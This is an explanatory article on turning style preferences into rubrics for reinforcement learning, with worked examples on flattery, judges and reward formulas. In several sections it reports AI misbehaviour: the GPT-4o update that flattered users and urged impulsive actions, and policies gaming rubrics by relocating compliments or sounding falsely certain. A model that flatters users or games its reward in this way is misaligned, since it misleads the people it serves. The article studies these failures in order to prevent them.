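# Turning style preferences into explicit rules for reinforcement learning, and the risks of training against self-written rubrics

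## What a style rubric is and why developers train against one

A style rubric is a written list of criteria for how a chatbot should word its answers, such as "does not open with praise" or "gives only the background needed to answer the question". Developers use these lists in reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A second language model checks each answer against the criteria, and the results determine the score. The method spread in 2025, mostly for open-ended tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Developers can use it to state style preferences directly, such as a dislike of flattery.

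### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The chatbot might open with "Great question! You clearly think like a baker" and then explain that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, or it might give only the explanation. The same model can produce both answers because it chooses its words partly at random. In this example, it opens with praise six times in ten, and the developer wants it to do so almost never.

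A line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of every conversation, might stop the praise. That is quick, but it doesn't change the model itself, as reinforcement learning does. The model in training is usually called the *policy*, and each answer it samples during training is a *rollout*. Suppose the policy writes ten rollouts for the bread question. A *judge*, usually another language model, scores each one against a *rubric*, which here has a single *criterion*, "does not open with praise". Four rollouts meet it and get a *reward* of 1, and the other six get 0, so the group's average is 0.4. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. After enough such prompts, the praise mostly disappears, without the developer having to write an ideal answer to the bread question.

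Real rubrics have more than one criterion. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. They call a yes-or-no item like the one about praise "atomic", and a rubric that gives graded scores on dimensions such as clarity "analytic".

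The criterion on praise captures only a small part of what the developer presumably wants, which is answers that respect the reader's time and intelligence. For example, a rollout that puts compliments only in the last line still gets full marks. Researchers call a score that stands in for a broader goal a *proxy reward*.

### What a reward learned from preferences leaves unsaid

The older way to get a reward, still widely used, is to learn it from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

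*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this stage of training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. His example is a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warm one first acknowledges that this sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember. Many people would reasonably pick the warm answer, but their votes don't record whether they liked the sympathy, the more concrete advice or the greater length. The reward model will therefore give higher scores to whatever tends to appear in winning answers.

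*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reducing human judgement to a reward as lossy compression. People judge many aspects of an answer, but the reward is one number, and it best preserves the traits that are easiest to detect, such as length, deference and formatting. Lambert also lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. Both sources rely on earlier studies for the point about length.

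How a slight tilt in the reward turns into a habit is a matter of simple arithmetic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work it out for an idealised version of RLHF. Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as an opening compliment. Let p be the share of answers that have it before training, and let the gap be the average reward of answers with the feature minus the average reward of answers without it. When the training pressure β is weak,

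change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × gap.

With p = 0.6, a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of praise and β = 0.5, the share of flattering openings rises by about six percentage points. If the gap favoured openings without praise, the share would fall. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect is largest when the policy flatters about half the time and zero when it never flatters. Under strong pressure, the average rewards no longer determine the direction, because a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase the share of flattery even if flattering answers score lower on average.

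The same formula explains why a written criterion should work. If the rubric deducts points for an opening compliment, the gap turns negative and the habit becomes less common. Training also makes any other trait that separates high-scoring from low-scoring answers more or less common, whether or not the developer had that trait in mind.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known style failure in a deployed chatbot came in April 2025. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was behaving wrongly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable" and put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million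 people a week.

The model did worse than flatter users. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The usual word for all this is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them through praise, agreement or undue validation.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and the balance among them shapes the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including changes to the handling of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither statement includes results from a training run without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal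 contributed to the change.

Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the evaluation and comparison results, and later called that the wrong decision. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But no evaluation in the release process measured it, although OpenAI did have a score for users' thumb ratings.

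### How far human preferences favour flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first substantial evidence, beyond a single bad update, that human votes generally reward flattery. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public human preference dataset released by Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those features. This model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, which made it about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also earned votes, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

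Small biases of this kind do appear in reward model scores. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several new answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

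In the most recent and most cautious study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since users are often right. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from rival models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

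The average combines very different results. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or about their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. Whether a preference dataset teaches flattery seems to depend on who votes and on the kind of question, so a general liking for flattery looks too simple an explanation. A developer who buys or collects hundreds of thousands of votes will have trouble telling what mix of voters and questions they contain.

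Written rules can bring annotators' biases back into training, although they need not inherit them, and Shapira and colleagues reasonably take their results as support for supervision by explicit rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading rubrics, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against them for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that stressed a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than paired rubrics that played it down. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause it; values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a judge can read a harmless-looking criterion such as "is supportive" as an instruction to reward flattery.

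### From principles to checklists

Developers introduced written rules into this kind of training gradually. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares two answers against stated principles and picks the better one. Lambert describes each choice as a new data point of the kind that human raters used to supply. The principles are explicit, but they affect the policy only through many such comparisons. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards followed in 2024. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this method as using short, combinable natural-language rules directly as rewards, mainly for safe behaviour.

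In 2025 the rules became specific to the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, by Viswanathan and colleagues, both give each training prompt its own list. Lambert reproduces a ten-item example for a prompt that asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. Five items are hard rules, including that the answer names exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. The other five are principles, which contain most of the style requirements, such as avoiding unnecessary detail and using informative and engaging language. A judge can check the number of artifacts by counting them, but deciding whether a paragraph is engaging takes the same sort of judgment that reward models were already making, except that the criterion is now named.

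Lambert attributes the growth of rubric training to the success of training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Developers hoped rubrics would make results on other tasks nearly as easy to check. But a person or a model has to write a rubric for every prompt, so developers often start with one general rubric per domain and let a language model fill in the details.

By 2026, developers commonly used rubrics in training. Lambert considers them an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four large Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include matters of style, such as expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. Shan and Shao add that companies often document these practices only in part,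 so there is no count of who uses rubrics or how heavily. The public evidence that rubrics help is also mostly about content rather than style. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with faulty rewards, mentions style choices and answer length among the things a developer might want to reward besides correctness, and warns that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

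Han and colleagues summarize the case for rubrics as being that they teach a policy the reasons behind a ranking, where preferences teach only the ranking, and that separate criteria give some protection against gaming. Rubrics do make grading more transparent, since a developer can read the list and see which item an answer failed. The claim about gaming is more doubtful. Most systems add the verdicts into one number before the training step, which discards the detail in the separate verdicts, and the policy has access to the reasons only through that number.

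### Two senses of "self-written"

A rubric can be self-written in two ways, and the risks differ.

A developer that writes its own style rubric lists the habits it dislikes, trains a model against the list, and then reports that the new model shows fewer of them. The report may be true, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether the answers got better, because the developer chose the habits, worded the criteria, and quite possibly used the same judge for training and testing.

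In the other sense, the model writes the criteria, applies them to its own answers, or both. Shan and Shao describe a system called EvoLM in which the criteria evolve along with the policy, from vague ones like "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to checkable ones that state the correct number. A separate judge, which training does not change, applies them. Shan and Shao see such self-improvement without outside supervision as one of the attractions of rubrics, but they warn that when rubric and policy change together, errors can compound and the meaning of a criterion can drift.

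Both senses can apply at once. Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K2, published its own rubrics and had the model compare its answers against them. Either sense can also apply alone, as when a developer writes the criteria but uses an unrelated judge, or when a model grades itself by a standard that outside experts wrote.

Either arrangement is risky because of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An independent test limits the damage, since a policy that has only learned what the training judge rewards will score worse with a different judge. But a test can be only partly independent. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatically generated rubrics, trained a model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, and tested it on 500 others. Experts had written the test rubrics, but the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored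 both the training answers and the test answers. The study's comparison between two ways of generating rubrics is still informative, because both had the same judge. The size of any improvement is harder to interpret, since a phrasing that this judge overrates would raise both the training reward and the test score.

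## Writing a style preference as a rule that can be checked

A complaint like "it keeps flattering me" can't serve as a reward. Someone first has to identify the behaviour behind it, describe that behaviour so that a judge can find it in an answer, and decide when it is acceptable. They then have to choose a judge and a form of verdict, and test the judge against human labels. These steps are fairly easy for the rule "no opening praise" but much harder for "fewer qualifiers", even though the two rules look similar.

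### From complaints to a named behaviour

Style rules are written from either user complaints or preference pairs, which are the recorded choices between two answers that reward models learn from. Complaints usually include a reason, but the people who complain may not resemble other users. Preference pairs are plentiful and cover ordinary use, but they don't record why one answer was chosen.

Complaints are often worded too broadly to use as rules. "Flattering" could mean compliments in the first sentence, agreement with a false claim, or an inflated verdict on a business plan. Each needs its own criterion, since a model that stops complimenting users may still agree with their errors. A simple way to separate them is to read a few dozen of the offending answers, mark the words that prompted the complaint, and group similar phrases. In the bread example, the marked words would be "Great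 question!" and "You clearly think like a baker", so the behaviour is praise of the user or the question at the start of an answer.

### Extracting rules from preference pairs

When there are thousands of pairs, a language model can do the first reading. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that reverses Constitutional AI by deriving principles from votes. A model sees one pair and its vote, and proposes principles that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups near-identical proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second, or is irrelevant. The procedure drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to predict the votes, and ranks the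 rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

A model that follows a good list of principles should reproduce the votes. The hardest trial used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 answer pairs rated by people, with every vote reversed, so that the right principles were the opposite of what a language model normally favours. Without a list, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes. With a list extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed votes on 65 other pairs. Without the testing and filtering steps, the lists did no better than chance on reversed votes. Asking a chatbot what is wrong with a batch of answers and putting its reply straight into a rubric skips the same steps.

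The method also finds preferences that few people would defend. Findeis and colleagues checked some suspicious-looking principles against about 13,000 votes. "Overly lengthy and lacks brevity" described the winning answer in 57.1% of the relevant pairs from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of those from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. In AlpacaEval, the answer with a numbered list won 73.4% of the time, though only 12% of the pairs differed in that way. A developer who copied these principles into a rubric would reward padding. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that a short list of principles loses detail, that several lists may fit the same votes equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that the voters had those principles in mind.

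*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns how paired answers differ before using the votes. The method represents the content of each answer as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A small network, a sparse autoencoder, then learns to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. A language model names each feature from examples, another checks the name on further pairs, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had explained their votes, and 60.4% of their reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

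Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If both answers in every pair open with praise, the votes can't show whether people like it. For Community Alignment, a single model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and the answers differ much more in topic than in style. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and vary a good deal in style and tone. A developer who wants to learn about style should therefore check that the answers differ in style before paying for votes.

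The expressed preferences also conflict between datasets. Informal language or slang raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM. The features contain little information about context, because Movva and colleagues represented only the answers after finding that adding the prompt didn't improve prediction. A feature like "praises the user" wouldn't indicate whether the user had asked for an opinion, so the developer has to supply the exceptions.

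Two newer methods generate whole rubrics. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), for multimodal generation, has a model write five candidate rubrics for each pair, checks whether they support the original preference, and merges related criteria into a compact list. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the rubric writer itself. A judge scores the preferred and rejected answers on every criterion, and the writer gets a higher reward when its rubric favours the preferred one. If the two answers score s⁺ and s⁻ on a criterion, that criterion contributes tanh((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ) before weighting, where τ sets the sensitivity. This value never exceeds 1, so a single criterion with a large score gap can't dominate.

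Both methods test rubrics against the votes, which is the step that mattered most in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. But if the voters enjoyed flattery, a rubric that rewards flattery will pass the test. Extraction is safest when a person reviews each proposed rule and accepts, rewrites or rejects it.

### Stating the criterion

A criterion should describe text that a judge can point to. Two careful people could disagree about whether a response "respects the reader", because that phrase describes an attitude. They can check "Does not begin with a compliment to the user or the question" by reading the opening of the response. The blog post *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* reproduces Moonshot AI's nearly identical rule for Kimi K2.

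Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add that each item should be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it without outside context or specialist knowledge. They also word pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a yes always counts in the answer's favour. If the judge's question is instead "Does the answer open with praise?", a yes indicates a fault, and a script that gives a point for every yes will train the model to flatter.

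Each item should also cover only one behaviour. A judge given the item "is concise and free of flattery" has no right verdict for a long answer without flattery, because the answer meets one condition and fails the other.

### Scope and exceptions

A developer writing a rule against opening praise has to decide how many sentences count as the opening. Two is safer than one, because a policy could satisfy a one-sentence rule by moving the compliment to the second sentence. The rule also needs exceptions. When a user asks whether an essay is good, "Yes, it's good, and the second paragraph is the strongest" answers the question, and when a user points out that a treaty dates from 1648 and not 1658, "Good catch" confirms the fact.

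The essay exception is unavoidable, because the praise is what the user asked for. The other is optional: "You're right, it was 1648" does the same work without a compliment, so the developer could leave "good catch" under the ban and accept a small loss of warmth. Allowing it raises a new difficulty, since "good catch" is only appropriate if the user's correction is right, and the judge would have to know the date of the treaty. Every exception makes the rule fairer and gives the judge one more thing to get wrong. A reasonable final wording might be:

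> The first two sentences contain no compliment to the user, their question or their work. An assessment the user asked for does not count as a compliment, and neither does a brief confirmation that the user is right about a fact.

The developer could also keep the rule short and apply it only to suitable prompts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, lets the judge return "cannot assess" when an answer lacks the information a criterion needs, and the scoring can then skip that criterion. A similar "does not apply" verdict would let the judge skip the rule on requests for feedback. But the policy would then get no guidance on those prompts, where inflated praise does the most damage.

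Scope matters especially for style rules because developers tend to apply the same ones to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on a fixed list with items such as "response is concise", and it did worse than models trained on lists written for each prompt. Their prompts came from medicine and science, and they attribute the difference to requirements and common errors that the fixed list missed. Style rules could fail similarly, since a length that suits a definition is too short for a detailed training plan.

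### How Rule-Based Rewards divide up a response

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards handle exceptions by sorting prompts first. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without preaching, and to help with harmless requests that sound dangerous. They divided the behaviour into 21 propositions, or yes/no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it states an inability to comply, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it includes a disclaimer.

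The propositions are neutral. Whether one is desirable depends on whether the prompt calls for a hard refusal (for example, to a request for malware), a soft refusal (for a user who is thinking of self-harm), or compliance. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but counts as a flaw in a hard refusal. The developer can therefore reuse one well-tested question to the judge and change only how the answer counts. The same design would use one proposition for opening praise, "opens with praise", and mark it as undesired for ordinary questions and acceptable for feedback requests.

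Rules then sort answers into five classes, based on combinations of the propositions. An ideal hard refusal apologises briefly, says that the model can't help, and adds nothing else. A refusal with imperfect style ranks lower, and an answer that contains forbidden content ranks last.

The judge may reply only "yes" or "no", and Mu and colleagues use the probability that it assigns to each word, so a doubtful case might count as 0.6 instead of a full yes. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, and rescaling so that the classes sum to one, gives the probability of each class. The total reward is

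R(total) = R(preference model) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is the probability of a proposition or class and each w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers per prompt with a known order of quality. For a prompt that deserves a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)) over all pairs, which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. With only about 20 weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

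Researchers from the team compared the models without knowing which was which. The model trained with rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but wrongly refused 15.3% of harmless requests. The rules did less well than human labels on style. In a smaller model, they raised the share of hard refusals in the ideal form from 0 to 76.7%, compared with 93.8% for human labels. The scoring used the same propositions as the rule training, which should have helped the rules if anything.

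Rules were easier to correct than human labels. The first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the training comparisons contained too few bad refusals of harmless prompts. The team had to add such refusals to the data and train again. In another experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. A developer can fix a similar problem in a proposition by rewriting the judge's prompt, and the change applies to all later verdicts.

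Mu and colleagues limit their argument to behaviour that can be broken down into propositions that are easy to judge. For an essay, they suggest combining a rule against slang with human preference data for qualities that are harder to judge, such as coherence.

### Code or a model as judge

Checks written in code take little compute, return the same verdict every time, and are unaffected by a confident tone. They suit rules on word counts, bullet points and banned phrases. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools such as web search safely, and checks every criterion with code except whether the agent refused a request, which a judge model decides. A refusal is harder to check with code because it can take almost any wording, whereas tool calls follow a fixed format. Many criteria come from reusable templates, such as "must call tool t", which becomes a criterion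 once someone fills in the name of the tool.

Most style rules are closer to the refusal example. To check for opening praise, a list of phrases would catch "Great question!" but miss "You clearly think like a baker". It might also flag "Good questions test one idea at a time", a sensible first line in an answer to a teacher who is writing an exam. Combining code with a model is a good option here. Code extracts the first two sentences, and a model judges them alongside the user's prompt. The model can then recognise a request for feedback without being distracted by the rest of the answer.

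A model judge has to be accurate enough on the particular criterion it checks. Mu and colleagues hand-labelled 518 answers and used them to test judges of four sizes, whose average accuracy, from smallest to largest, was 43.8%, 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. Accuracy on single propositions did not always rise with size. On whether a refusal contained additional content, the smallest judge was right 91.7% of the time, the next two 8.2% and 10.1%, and the largest 88.8%. Training on the verdicts of a judge that is nearly always wrong on a yes/no question would push the policy in the wrong direction. Even the largest judge's accuracy varied by criterion, from 99.1% on disclaimers and 90.9% on apologies to 82.9% on whether an answer fully met the request. The team tuned the judge's prompts by hand on the same labelled answers, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

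### Yes/no, graded or pairwise

A yes/no verdict is the easiest to test. It suits opening praise, which is usually either there or not. But one mild compliment gets the same penalty as a paragraph of flattery.

A graded verdict records differences of degree, but judges often miss the exact grade. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels and had Gemini 3 Flash grade them. It matched the label on 87.0% of the yes/no verdicts about factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness, it chose the exact level in only 38 to 58% of cases, though it was within one level in 85 to 93%. The set has only one yes/no criterion, so these results don't establish which kind of verdict is more reliable in general.

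Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up separate yes/no verdicts with fixed weights, which the researchers describe as potentially brittle. They also note that explicit weighting is easier to interpret. That is a strong reason for a developer who wants to remove a specific habit to accept separate verdicts, since a single grade doesn't show whether praise in the answer lowered it.

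In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. This suits qualities such as warmth, where people can often rank two answers without being able to grade either. But *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a comparison, like a human vote, collapses all the criteria into one choice. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that rubric-guided comparisons averaged 89.4 on preference benchmarks, against 84.3 for the best conventional open reward model. However, the comparison judge had 235 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rubric system averaged 82.6. The reward models also had no rubric, so the result doesn't show that comparing answers works better than checking them one at a time.

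When the criteria are separate, it helps to ask the judge about only one per call, as Rao and Callison-Burch do, because its assessment of one quality can otherwise affect its verdict on another. This requires a call for every criterion on every answer, so the number of calls grows quickly in training.

### Testing the judge against human labels

Suppose a person reads 200 answers and finds that 40 open with praise. The judge flags 44 answers, 36 of them rightly.

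| | Person: praise | Person: no praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: praise | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Judge: no praise | 4 | 152 | 156 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 36/44 or 82%. Recall is the share of real cases that the judge flags, 36/40 or 90%. Raw agreement is (36 + 152)/200, or 94%.

That last figure sounds better than it is, because most answers contain no praise. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The person says "praise" for 20% of answers and the judge for 22%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on praise in 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of cases and on no praise in 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4%, which makes 66.8% in all. Kappa is the achieved improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

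κ = (0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.82.

The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of zero. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 87.0% agreement on factual accuracy corresponds to a kappa of only 0.64. When they had two judges grade the same reports from research agents, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Human labels are also imperfect. A second round of annotation on 50 of the synthetic conversations agreed with the reference labels at an average kappa of 0.69.

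A sample of 200 answers also gives a rough estimate of recall, because recall depends only on the 40 that contain praise. Finding 36 of those 40 is compatible with a true recall of about 77% to 96%.

For training, whether the judge's errors are random or systematic matters more than how many there are. The eight false alarms are 5% of the 160 clean answers. Random errors would do little harm, since an answer with opening praise would earn the point 10% of the time and a clean one 95% of the time. The gap in average reward would shrink from 1 to 0.85 and still favour clean openings. But a judge that misclassifies one kind of reply will probably keep doing so. If all eight false alarms were replies like "Yes, it's a good essay" or "Good catch", the policy would earn more on those prompts by withholding approval. It would learn to open with a criticism or an evasive answer when the essay is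 good, and to fix an error without telling users that they were right.

The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Once only 1% of answers open with praise, 1,000 answers contain ten real cases. The same judge catches nine of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision falls from 82% to about 15%, and most penalties go to answers that don't open with praise. A developer should therefore label a separate batch of feedback requests and factual corrections before training, and repeat the test on fresh answers during training.

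Separate error rates can also show that a judge detects mostly one kind of violation of a criterion. When Rao and Callison-Burch used their judge to check answer length, it detected 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. If this judge supplied the reward in training against padding, it would miss most of the padding.

If a judge fails the test, the usual remedy is to read its mistakes, rewrite its prompt and test again. Mu and colleagues often had to do this several times per proposition. Adding a few marked examples to the prompt can also help. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on graded chemistry answers, five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, although 32 verdicts that had been right became wrong. The final test needs answers that nobody used for tuning.

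### Why "fewer qualifiers" is harder

The complaint behind this rule is usually fair. "You might perhaps want to consider adding a little salt" has three qualifiers and needs none. Code could count words like "might", "perhaps" and "possibly" and take off points for each, but it would also penalize "This mole might be cancerous", where removing "might" leaves a claim that nobody can support from a description of the mole. To tell the two apart, a judge has to know how certain the claim is, and that information isn't in the text. The criterion therefore can't be self-contained in the sense that Gunjal and colleagues ask for.

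Preference data doesn't separate honest doubt from evasion either. In Anthropic's data, Movva and colleagues found that a feature they describe as "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer" lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A rule based on this feature would penalise both. Definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points on Reddit, while definitive opinions lost 8 in PRISM.

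Narrower rules can deal with parts of the complaint:

- Ban phrases that almost never express doubt, such as "it is worth noting that". Code can check this.
- Allow one qualifier per claim, which rules out "may possibly". A model can judge this from the text alone.
- Require a qualifier to say what the doubt depends on. "This might fail in acid soil" passes, and "this may not always be the case" fails.

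The third rule is the most useful and the riskiest, because a plain "I'm not sure" also fails it, even when the model has nothing more to say. None of the three rules helps the judge decide whether a specific, well-worded doubt is justified. The judge needs a reference answer or reliable knowledge of the subject to do that. A developer who has neither would do better to leave such doubts unpenalised than to penalise them by number, because that penalty rewards the policy for sounding sure whatever the evidence.

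The test set should also include plenty of questions on which experts are uncertain, labeled by people who know the subject, and the developer should count errors on those questions separately. An ordinary sample of 200 answers might include only ten to such questions, and a judge could get all ten wrong and still reach 95% agreement.

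## From verdicts to reward: weights, vetoes and the training step

A judge that checks an answer against four criteria returns four verdicts, but the training step needs one number. Developers can add the verdicts up, let one of them override the rest, or ask the judge for an overall grade. The choice matters for style rules because, under some formulas, training discourages a correct answer that opens with a compliment and encourages a wrong answer that doesn't.

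### Adding up the points

The most common formula gives each criterion a weight and pays out the share of the total weight that an answer earns. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each w is a weight and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

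Take the question about bread in the fridge again, with four criteria. Two concern content and two concern style, including a rule against self-justification, meaning remarks in which an answer vouches for its own quality. The policy writes four answers:

| Answer | Correct (3) | Answers the question (2) | No opening praise (1) | No self-justification (1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes | 6/7 = 0.857 |
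| B | no | yes | yes | yes | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7/7 = 1 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | 2/7 = 0.286 |

Rao and Callison-Burch also allow negative weights for faults. The judge reports whether each fault is present, each fault found lowers the total by the size of its weight, and only the positive weights count in the denominator. If opening praise and self-justification each lose a point, A scores (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, B scores 0.4, C scores 1 and D scores 0. Their framework limits scores to the range 0 to 1, so if D also opened with praise, its score of −0.2 would be raised to 0, the same as without the praise. If a rubric lists only faults, the score starts at 1 and falls with each penalty, so an almost empty answer can get full marks.

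The exact weights may matter less than which criteria are on the list. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Dropping the labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. One explanation they offer for why removing the pitfalls made no difference is that a model writing pitfalls can't easily anticipate the mistakes a policy will make. Style rubrics could have the same problem, because most style rules describe faults.

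### What the training step does with the reward

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm for rubric rewards, compares each rollout's reward with its group's average, as in the first bread example. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, and training reinforces rollouts with a positive advantage.

The mean of the four rewards above is 0.679, so A's advantage is +0.179, B's is −0.107, C's is +0.321 and D's is −0.393. The same advantage applies to every word of an answer, so this update makes A's compliment a little more likely along with its explanation of starch. Over many prompts, compliments should still become less common, because answers like C get larger advantages than answers like A.

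*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version of GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, this turns A's +0.179 into about +0.65 and leaves the signs unchanged. The division has a bigger effect once the policy gets the content right. Suppose all four answers are correct and relevant, none justifies itself, and two open with praise. Their rewards are 6/7, 6/7, 1 and 1. The advantages are ±0.071 before the division and ±1 after it. A style criterion worth one point in seven now produces advantages as large as a correctness criterion would if the answers split evenly on it. Weights settle conflicts between criteria within a group, but they do little to limit a style criterion's effect when the answers differ on nothing else.

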